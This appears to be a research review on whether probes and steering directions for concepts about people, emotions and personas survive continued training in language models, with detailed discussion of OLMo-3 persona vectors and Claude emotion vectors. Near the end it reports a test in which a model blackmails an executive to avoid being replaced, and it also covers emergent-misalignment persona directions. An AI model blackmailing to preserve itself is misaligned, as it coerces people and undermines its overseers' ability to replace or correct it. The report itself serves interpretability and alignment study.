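# Whether probes and steering directions for human-related concepts survive continued training

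## What probes and steering directions are, and what it means for one to survive training

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, and many recognisable concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers use these directions to detect a concept with a simple classifier, called a probe, or they add a steering direction to the numbers so that the model behaves as though the concept were present. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* and call the two uses representation reading and representation control. Their typical concepts are honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking.

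Researchers find a direction like this in one version of one model. Developers usually train the model further, and every update changes the numbers the researchers used to find the direction. Whether the old direction still works afterwards matters especially for concepts about people, because some proposals for aligning AI systems (getting their goals to match what people want) would define the system's goal in terms of such a concept.

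### Goals that refer to people

Suppose an AI system has a goal that refers to humans or their preferences. The system knows about humans only through its learned model of the world, so the goal has to refer to them through something in that model. As the system keeps learning, the model that the goal depends on changes.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an early version of this problem. An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent upgrades or replaces that model, and a goal written in the old terms may have no definite meaning in the new ones. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined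 objects in a quantum model. If the agent adopts such a model, its goal doesn't specify which quantum states count as being at that temperature.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new ontology into states of the old one. A function U assigns a utility to each old state, and a map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so each new state gets the expected utility of its distribution. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should match the direct prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold for predictions of what the agent will sense.

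He tried this on an agent that models a corridor as four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A hill-climbing search found a φ that maps the new right end to the old right end with certainty and splits the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated goal is sensible, with utility 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere.

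The example favors the method because the agent can see the right end. If the goal were to stand on the third of the four squares, which looks just like the second, de Blanc's matrix would give utility 1 to the fourth new square and about 0.5 to the third. So the method exactly preserves a goal tied to something the agent can perceive, but blurs one defined only by a place in the old model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

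John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a related difficulty with human values. He argues that what people value is a function of latent variables, which are things a mind infers rather than observes directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing years ago is living happily, and never find out. The pointers problem is to establish what in the world, or in an AI's own world-model, corresponds to the variables in the human's model, and what "corresponds" means. An AI needs to solve it to serve human values. The problem sometimes has an answer. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different world-model could recognise the pattern that "tree" refers to. But there is no answer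 when, for example, a person values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the human's model may predict badly, while one that doesn't may lack the variables that the values are about.

A pointer to humans inside an AI that continues training is subject to both Wentworth's problem and de Blanc's. Someone first has to find the right concept in the AI's model, which is Wentworth's problem of matching concepts between two minds. The concept then has to keep its meaning as the model changes, which is de Blanc's problem, since it arises between two stages of one mind. Researchers can already study a modest version of this second problem, because language models contain directions for concepts about people and developers continue to train these models.

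### Activations, probes and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Most experiments take it from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a researcher has four user messages, two from children and two from adults, and the model computes a two-number activation h at the end of each.

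| Writer | Activation h | Probe score, w·h + b | Projection, v·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| child | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| child | (4, 2) | 1 | 8 |
| adult | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| adult | (2, 2) | −1 | 4 |

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score, w·h + b, whose sign determines the classification. With w = (1, −1) and b = −1, both children's messages score 1 and both adults' messages score −1. Researchers commonly report a probe's quality as its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC here is 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

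The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. The children's activations average (3, 1) and the adults' average (1, 1), so v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Projecting each message's activation onto v ranks three of the four child–adult pairs correctly and ties the other, for an AUC of 0.875. Although w and v come from the same four messages, they are 45 degrees apart, because the probe's weights subtract the second coordinate to cancel variation that both groups share, while v depends only on the group averages.

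Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv. With α = 1, the adult's message at (0, 0) moves to (2, 0), exactly where a child's message was, so the later layers should respond as they would to a child. Adding w instead moves it to (1, −1). The probe scores that point 1, "child", but no message of either sort produced an activation there, so we can't be sure how the later layers will respond.

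In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measure steering by how much the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one rises with each unit of the multiplier α. Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, this slope correlated at 0.76 with the distance between the two group means relative to the scatter within each group. Steering remains uneven across concepts within a single model.

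All of this assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction. Bartoszcze and colleagues see much stronger support for the claim that some concepts are represented this way than for the claim that all are. They mention a model that encoded the state of a game board non-linearly, and a linear probe can miss a concept that is encoded like that.

### What further training consists of

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make each next token more probable across a vast body of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the model to predict the next token, but on example conversations with good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a person or another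 model prefers one. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage as a reference.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program that checks a sum or runs code. Distillation means fine-tuning on text that a stronger model wrote, and developers can do it at almost any point in training.

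These stages differ in how they affect a model's representation of people. Pretraining rewards whatever helps predict what people write, and a better model of people helps a good deal. SFT and DPO shape how the assistant treats the user, so a concept such as "harmful" comes to affect its responses in new ways. RL on mathematics rewards correct answers, so any change it makes to the direction for a user's mood is a by-product. A direction's survival through one stage is therefore only limited evidence that it will survive another.

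### Four tests that can disagree

In this report, a handle is a probe or steering direction that researchers use to read or change one concept in a model. Researchers take the handle from one version of the model, and developers then train that model further. Saying that the handle survived this training can mean any of four things.

1. *Frozen reading*: the old probe, with w and b unchanged, still tells cases with the concept from cases without it in the later model. A probe refitted on the later model serves as the ceiling.
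2. *Frozen steering*: adding the old v to the later model's activations still changes its behaviour in the old way.
3. *Same direction*: a direction fitted afresh on the later model points the same way as the old one.
4. *Same referent*: the handle still picks out the same things in the world, including in cases where the concept and its usual signs come apart.

Suppose further training adds 3 to the second coordinate of every activation in the table. The frozen probe now scores the children's messages −2 and the adults' −4, so it classifies every message as an adult's and its accuracy falls to 50%. Its AUC is still 1, the difference of means is still (2, 0), and a refitted probe would need only a new constant, b = 2. The concept has not meaningfully changed. Conversely, a refitted direction can rotate away from the old one while the frozen probe still classifies well, because a moderate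 rotation leaves much of the separation along the old axis.

Comparisons of angles also need a control. The probe w and the difference of means v are 45 degrees apart even without further training, so a researcher who compared a probe from the old model with a difference of means from the new one would report a large rotation even if training had changed nothing. Probes fitted to different samples of the same activations will also differ somewhat.

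Even within one unchanged model, a direction that can be used to read a concept may not work for steering it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that linear probes can predict partway through a chain of reasoning whether the final answer will be right. Their predictions are above chance from early on and improve as the reasoning proceeds, but the paper cautions that the direction a probe recovers may not be the best one for steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness with a probe's weights at a single layer changed the probe's reading at that layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers did affect the output. So when an old direction stops steering a later model, the model may now represent the concept differently, or its later layers may simply damp a change made at a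 single layer more than they used to.

For pointers, the referent test matters most and is the hardest to run. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state means "dog", in which case the horse was an error, or "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there was no error. Landau and Keren draw on theories that tie content to function, so that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. Probes raise much the same problem. A high AUC shows that a direction correlates with the labels in the test set, but not whether it represents the labelled concept or something else that correlates with those labels equally well.

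Concepts about people have look-alikes that are easy to name. The blog post *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* considers an AI whose motivation attaches to its internal concept of human flourishing, and warns that the activations might instead stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing", perhaps only in a YouTube video. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the same worry with cameras that someone has tampered with so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is close to Wentworth's problem.

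A direction's readings can lose their meaning without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction fitted to separate factual from non-factual answers, using activations from Gemma 3 27B as it processed a "yes" or "no" to a factual question. When a prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave a few reversed examples, the direction classified held-out factual answers as non-factual and vice versa. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. The researchers suspected that they had found a direction for whichever answer the situation called for, so they refitted it with opposite-day prompts among the training examples. The refitted direction still inverted when they replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness, or one in which the model ends up describing itself as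 a god. The inversion affected questions on the topic under discussion, while readings for generic questions stayed roughly the same.

Anyone comparing a model before and after training therefore has to use the same context for both. The choice of test questions also matters, because Lampinen and colleagues' direction held up on generic questions, which are the natural ones to test. A researcher who checked only those would conclude that a probe still worked even if it misclassified the questions in dispute.

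### Facts, characters and judgements

Human-related concepts differ in what determines the right answer, so training probably doesn't affect them all in the same way. Theory offers little help in sorting them so far. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post on the mathematics of concepts, criticizes the existing typology and the shortage of carefully worked examples. A rough division into three groups is enough here.

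Some concepts are facts about people, such as a user's age, profession or beliefs. In principle, one could check a probe's reading by asking the person. But the probe may be detecting wording associated with the concept, so a probe for "child" may be a probe for short sentences and spelling mistakes. Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of the message, shows how much the model's internals add.

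The first question about a direction for an emotion is whose emotion it represents. Fear in a text may belong to the user, to a character in a story, or to the voice in which the model is writing. A direction for a persona often represents a manner of speaking rather than a real person. Post-training gives the model one fairly steady voice, so one would expect it to change the representations of emotions and personas more than those of other concepts, though this is a guess until someone measures it.

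The remaining kind is human judgements, of which researchers most often probe "harmful" and "true". People set the standard for harm, and once an assistant learns to refuse some requests, "harmful" and "the sort of request to refuse" become hard to tell apart in its activations. Truth does not depend on anyone's judgement, but researchers train a truth probe on statements that people have labelled. On any ordinary test set, "true" coincides with "what an informed person would call true", though the two differ in the tampered camera example.

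### Stable concepts or a reorganised model

Wentworth gave the reason for optimism in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Neural networks trained only to predict end up with simple internal embeddings of "tree", often a single direction, although the training objective doesn't require one. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would also contain the trees, but with no convenient way to pick them out. A network doesn't have the capacity to track every molecule, so it keeps summaries of whatever is relevant far away. Wentworth calls a concept that provides such a summary a natural abstraction, and "human" should be one for the same reason "tree" is. He suggests that human values are one component of the summary of humans, roughly as branching patterns are for trees. He estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

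On this view a concept that helps to predict human text has no reason to go away, because further training still needs it.

A hypothesis about separately trained models supports the same view. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world as the models become more capable. The evidence for it has since weakened. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance, and the growth of global similarity with model size largely disappeared. Agreement about local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie closest to which, survived the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between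 them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicting conclusions in this literature to different criteria for alignment.

A concept direction is a single line across the whole space, so if inputs have similar neighbours in two models, that gives more reason to expect a refitted probe to work than an old one. But a model that trains further starts from its own weights, so an old direction is more likely to work in it than in a separately trained model.

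The case for reorganisation starts from the possibility that some concepts are not worth keeping. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, takes depression as its example. People talk about depression as one hidden cause, but many psychologists regard it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed enough model might track all of these phenomena and have no variable for depression. People would still want their depression gone, and an AI that only convinced them it was gone would have failed them. On the post's account, the AI need not keep the human concept as long as people would judge that its estimates track what they mean, as a patient may trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own. So a model can lose a concept and still refer to what people meant by it, provided something in the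 new model serves the same function.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights resembled one another more than trained models did, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on CKA, a standard similarity measure. The paper concludes that learning actively differentiates representations. This is weaker evidence than it looks about whether probes and steering directions survive continued training, because untrained networks resemble one another due to their shared architecture, and the paper compares different models rather than the same model at different points in training.

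If a model's concepts about people are stable, a frozen probe should perform nearly as well as a refitted one, on both awkward and easy cases, and the gap should not widen as the model learns more. If a better model reorganises those concepts, the gap should grow as the model learns more about people. The refitted probe should also change, which would be stronger evidence of reorganisation. It might become less accurate, need several directions instead of one, or classify borderline cases differently. A probe for depression might change in these ways if the model split depression into several concepts.

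If a frozen probe fails but a refitted one does as well as ever, the result fits neither expectation neatly, because the concept is still there but its encoding has moved. Wentworth argued only that a simple embedding would exist, and *Alignment By Default* ends with a wish for a way to translate an embedding into new systems. Refitting does this when fresh labels are available. But a goal tied to the old vector would no longer track the concept if nobody refit it.

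Passing such a test can also be weak evidence. Briefly fine-tuning a model on arithmetic does not cause an ontological crisis, and both expectations predict that a direction for the user's age will survive it. Much of the further training that researchers can study is also brief and aimed at something other than people. Experiments that could distinguish the two expectations need a lot of training that improves the model's understanding of people, and test cases on which the earlier and later versions disagree.

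## Persona directions followed through the whole training of OLMo-3

A model learns most of what it represents about people during pretraining, so pretraining is a demanding test of whether an old direction keeps working. Running this test requires checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, which few developers release. The developers of OLMo-3, an open family of language models, publish one roughly every 4 billion tokens. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous character traits across 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. It then tests the same directions on the assistant produced by post-training that model.

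These traits describe how a speaker behaves, so the study is only indirect evidence about directions for human-related concepts. Its strength is that the first and last directions are about 6 trillion training tokens apart.

### Persona vectors and the persona selection model

The method comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), who called a direction for a character trait a persona vector. They worked with models that had already been post-trained. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) made the model display a trait, and a contrasting prompt suppressed it. The vector was the difference between the model's mean activations under the two prompts, and steering with it induced the trait. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress the further result that prompts and fine-tuning data both shift a model's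 character along these same vectors.

Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for the hypothesis their post is named after. The hypothesis is that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text about people requires it, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, directions for character traits should already exist in the base model and should still work after post-training. If post-training instead builds its own representation of character, a vector from the base model should have little effect on the Assistant.

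### How the vectors were made comparable

Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote the instructions as descriptions of a character called Alex. For evil, one description gives Alex a clear intent to cause harm and the other gives him a strong ethical compass. A situation follows, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and the model continues the text. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 prompts of each kind per trait.

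A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed a threshold of 50 on both. Much of the output at early checkpoints is nonsense, and the filter keeps it out of the vector. However, the method can't find a direction until the model can write coherent text that shows the trait, so a direction may exist earlier than the study can detect it.

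For each surviving continuation the researchers averaged the residual-stream activations over the generated tokens at one layer, and the difference between the two group means is the persona vector v. They then steered with

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered, and c is a coefficient, usually 0.5.

The scaling matters because the typical length of an activation changes a lot during pretraining, especially early on. If it is 10 at one checkpoint and 40 at a later one, a vector of length 5 would be half as long as the early activations but only an eighth as long as the later ones, and the weaker effect at the later checkpoint would look as though the concept had faded. With c = 0.5, the added vector has length 5 at the early checkpoint and 20 at the later one. Dividing by ‖v‖ also removes the effect of how far apart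 the two groups are in the model that supplied the vector. The formula doesn't equalise how strongly the later layers respond to an added vector of a given relative size, and the researchers retuned some coefficients for the post-trained models.

The outcome is how much steering raises the judge's trait score, on average, compared with unsteered text. The test covers 20 neutral situations that were not used to make the vector, with ten continuations of each.

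### When each direction first appears

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model's continuations were incoherent. After 12.6 billion, about 0.2% of pretraining, the researchers could extract vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness. These vectors steered the checkpoint they came from by 10, 12 and 17 points respectively.

After that, the effects differed by trait. The evil direction produced shifts of about 9 to 20 points for the rest of pretraining, with no clear upward trend. The shift for impolite rose to 38 points by the end. The humorous direction appeared at 21 billion tokens with no significant effect and never passed 9 points in pretraining, which the researchers attribute to the linguistic skill humour requires. The shift for sycophantic varied widely, from 7 points at one checkpoint to 42 at the next. With only 20 test situations, a single value can easily be off by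 several points.

Two controls, run at five checkpoints, test whether the steering effect is specific to the trait. One replaces the vector with a random direction of equal length. The other keeps the same continuations but flips each one's label with probability one half before taking the difference of means. The second is stronger because it uses the same activations as the real vector and randomizes only their link to the trait. Both controls had effects near zero or, for sycophantic, mostly below zero, while the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect. The controls cover steering a checkpoint with its own vector, but not the transfers from early checkpoints to the finished assistant, where the effects are much smaller.

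### What an early vector does to the finished assistant

The earliest persona vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity near 0, so 0.3 is a real overlap. Similarity to the final vector rises steadily afterwards, and most of the movement happens early.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that vectors from very early in training still steer the fully post-trained model and that the same direction persists throughout training, but their results support a weaker claim. The table shows how much the trait score rises when vectors from three sources steer the final assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

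| Trait | Earliest vector | Vector from the final base model | Vector refitted on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 4.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 0.8 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The earliest evil vector raises the score by 0.09 points out of 100. This is statistically significant, probably because the unsteered assistant scores so close to zero that any consistent rise is detectable, but the effect is too small to count as steering. The earliest humorous vector has no significant effect, and no impolite vector has one until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through the run. Only the sycophantic vector transfers noticeably from the start, and it also moved least during pretraining.

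Vectors with low cosine to the final direction can still steer successfully, but mostly at checkpoints near the one they came from, or for one trait. If a vector's steering effect were proportional to its component along the final direction, a vector with cosine 0.3 would have about 30% of the final vector's effect, but for evil the figure is under 1%. One explanation is that the response has a threshold, because a continuation is usually either malicious or not, and a weak push rarely makes it malicious.

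The final base vector does much better, with between a third and three-fifths of the refitted vector's effect for every trait except humorous. Post-training may have moved the direction, but the format also changed. The base vectors come from third-person stories about Alex, while the researchers tested transfer in the assistant's own chat format. (For impolite, they also steered at a different layer and strength.) In the final base model, the researchers extracted an evil vector in three ways, from character descriptions, from dialogues and from short narratives. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, even though they came from the same model, and each steered evil in at least two of the three formats. Since a change of format alone can lower the cosine this much, a cosine of 0.3 across all of pretraining seems less dramatic.

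A replication on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, separates the two effects better because the researchers also steered its final base model, with no post-training or change of format in between. Vectors from the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, raised evil by 3 points (not distinguishable from zero), sycophantic by 16 and impolite by 11. Vectors from near the end raised them by 14, 26 and 24. Early vectors therefore lose about two-fifths to four-fifths of their effect through continued pretraining alone.

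On the post-trained Apertus assistant, sycophantic and impolite vectors from the first 2 trillion tokens of training mostly gave less than 10 points. Vectors from about 3 trillion tokens on, a fifth of the way through training, gave 17 to 39. Evil vectors were weak at every stage, but the researchers used a smaller coefficient for the later ones, so the evil vectors weren't all tested at the same strength.

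*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes structure that forms early and that later training refines. It fitted directions for six categories of moral concern at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a smaller relative of OLMo-3. The average cosine between the six directions rose from 0.06 in the untrained network to about 0.3 within a few thousand steps, then drifted down slowly. This measures only the angles between the directions. All six could rotate together without changing it, so stable angles do not imply that a probe fitted earlier in training still works.

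### Where post-training changes the effect

OLMo-3's post-training consisted of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the vectors after each stage and found that most of the suppression happened during DPO. The evil vector from the final base model raised the score by 24 points after SFT, 13 after DPO and 11 after reinforcement learning.

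Refitting a vector at a later stage shows whether the old one lost its effect because the direction moved or because the model became harder to steer. Evil vectors refitted after SFT and after DPO had effects of 32 and 17 points, and the old vector had about three-quarters of the refitted one's effect at both stages. For humorous, the share was a little under 30% at both stages. DPO weakened the old and refitted vectors by about the same proportion, which suggests that it made the model harder to steer toward the trait without moving the direction much. The researchers say that post-training "only tunes its volume", which seems about right for DPO.

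Directions appear to move in the step from base model to SFT. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a clearer case in the Olmo models with a probe for whether the model is being tested. The probe directions after SFT, after DPO and in the reasoning version had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. The base model's direction had a cosine of only 0.72 with them in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. That concept isn't about people, but its direction moved at the same stage as the persona directions.

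For impoliteness, the vector refitted on the SFT model moved that model by only 2.5 points, which the researchers attribute to the polite examples in its training. Yet the vector from the final base model, applied at a different layer and with a higher coefficient, moved the same SFT model by 20 points, so the model could still be made rude. Either the refitted vector was poor, because a model trained to be polite produces little rude text to fit it on, or the researchers steered too weakly with it. A refitted direction is a fair upper limit for comparison only when the later model can produce the data needed to fit it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a similar workaround, in which a persona vector taken from a related fine-tuned variant worked on a model where the standard method could not extract one.

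### Whether post-training elicits or installs a persona

Moskvoretskii and colleagues read their results as support for the persona selection model, in which pretraining forms the traits and post-training elicits them. The transfer from the final base model supports this. If SFT and DPO had built a new representation of evil, a base vector would not have more than half the effect of a refitted one. But the direction that carries over into post-training is the one from late pretraining, and the table gives little evidence that this direction already existed at 0.2% of pretraining.

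Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data such as insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly, show similar but smaller effects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misaligned-persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and injected it into another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, got misaligned answers up to 45% of the time by injecting a set of persona directions into a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning. He notes that the origin of these directions remains open because he took them from an instruction-tuned model. They existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but post-training could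 have created them.

Behavioural experiments give some independent support to the idea that post-training elicits traits formed earlier. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a base model on stories, before any Assistant training, and found that the characters' habits carried over to newly prompted characters who resembled them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil values from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. This fits elicitation well, but it also means that auditing a base model by its behaviour could miss such values.

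The four traits in the OLMo-3 study are also a slightly odd test of the hypothesis, because three of them are vices that post-training discourages, while the hypothesis mainly concerns the Assistant. The assistant axis, a direction for assistant-like character that also exists in base models, is more direct evidence. Marks and colleagues caution that representations that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than ones it creates, so researchers would tend to find the reused ones. They also expect the case for elicitation to weaken as developers scale up post-training.

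### Whether the vector still means the same trait

Steering tests how adding a vector to a model's activations changes its output. The study does not test whether a vector from an earlier checkpoint, left unchanged, can distinguish cruel characters from kind ones in a later model. A goal that refers to people would depend on that ability.

There is also a general reason to doubt that successful steering identifies a concept. To a first approximation, the later layers multiply a change in activation by a matrix J to get the change in the model's output scores. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer identically, even if they point in very different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compared pairs of vectors for five traits, extracted by different methods, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32. The steered outputs differed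 little within each pair. This may partly be because both vectors were weak. The reported effect sizes compare steered outputs with each other, not with unsteered text, so they don't rule this out, but the algebraic argument doesn't depend on this experiment.

The conduct captured by the OLMo-3 vectors changed during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a model label the evil continuations by motive, using a psychologist's four categories: harm as a means, harm from wounded pride, harm for an ideal and harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining, while wounded pride and idealism stayed rare. Among the sycophantic continuations, evasive answers declined steadily. In Apertus, harm for pleasure also became more common, but evasive answers did not show the same decline. The labels describe the text that went into each vector, and the researchers checked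 the evil ones against only about 30 human annotations. Still, the "evil" vector at 0.2% of pretraining averages over somewhat different conduct from the one at the end.

The consistency of the "evil" label depends on the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which decides at every checkpoint which texts count as evil. It agreed with human raters on 91% of pairs, but these were easy cases in which it had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Replacing it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave almost the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93 for each trait, but quite different effect sizes. When evil vectors extracted from dialogues were used to steer dialogues, the score rose by 19 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, while with DeepSeek the average rose from 1.5 to 47.8.

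The four traits may also not be four independent tests, since the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel through pretraining. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that directions for seven traits fell into two groups in several model families, with honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility in one and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence in the other. Vectors like these may partly track a coarse distinction between good and bad character.

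The published samples show that a vector can match the concept it is named after only loosely. At 21 billion tokens, the researchers steered the model towards sycophancy and gave it a situation in which Alex's manager asks whether an obviously worse process is an improvement. In the steered continuation, somebody tells Alex that it is, his clients smile, and everyone loves him. The judge scored this 79 for sycophancy, defined as telling people what they want to hear, although Alex flatters nobody. In the unsteered continuation, Alex says he guesses the new process is a good thing, which is arguably closer to the definition. A direction that only made text cheerful and approving would also have passed this test.

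## Emotion directions and the assistant axis before and after post-training

Persona vectors from OLMo-3's final base model still steered the post-trained assistant, though more weakly than refitted vectors. Post-training can also change how strongly the model's activations point along a direction without steering, even if the direction itself stays the same. Two 2026 studies compare post-trained models with their base models. One mostly measures activation levels along emotion directions, and the other mostly measures whether directions for characters have moved.

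### Extracting and testing emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion concepts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote the data itself. For each emotion it produced 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight, about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions forbade the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. If m_e is the mean for emotion e and m̄ is the mean across all the emotions, the emotion vector is

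v_e = m_e − m̄.

They then ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions along which the model's activations varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Across a large set of unrelated documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that express its emotion. In a better test, the researchers varied only the dose of Tylenol that a user mentions taking. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls as the dose becomes life-threatening. This would not happen if the vectors tracked only frightened wording.

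Steering also changed the model's behavior. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a test where an AI agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an early snapshot of the model did so 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

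These vectors mostly represent the emotion of whoever is speaking at the current token. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate, nearly orthogonal directions for the other speaker's emotion, and neither set was specific to the user or the Assistant. Readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before a reply begins, correlated at 0.87 with readings on the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A reading at the colon therefore mainly reflects the emotion of the reply and is a much weaker measure of how the user feels.

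They also tried to fit a probe for a speaker's lasting emotional state, including emotions the speaker hides. When the speaker was hiding an emotion, the probe picked the right one out of 15 in 76% of cases, compared with 6.7% by chance. But the natural documents that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

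### The same emotion vectors on the base model

For the comparison across post-training, Sofroniew and colleagues used one set of vectors, the set from the post-trained model, on both models. They took the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon before the reply, on neutral questions and on emotionally charged prompts, such as a user who has stopped talking to other people because only the AI listens. A selection of the changes, averaged over all prompts, gives the pattern:

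| Emotion | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Desperate | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
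| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

These cosines are small, but they also vary within a narrow range. The base model's values for all 171 emotions lie between −0.028 and 0.035, and the change for "brooding" is nearly two-thirds of that range. The researchers describe the shift as one towards less pleasant and less intense emotions. The shift towards less intense emotions looks better supported to me than the shift towards less pleasant ones, because "serene" and "thankful" rose along with "gloomy", while "spiteful" and "vindictive" fell along with "playful".

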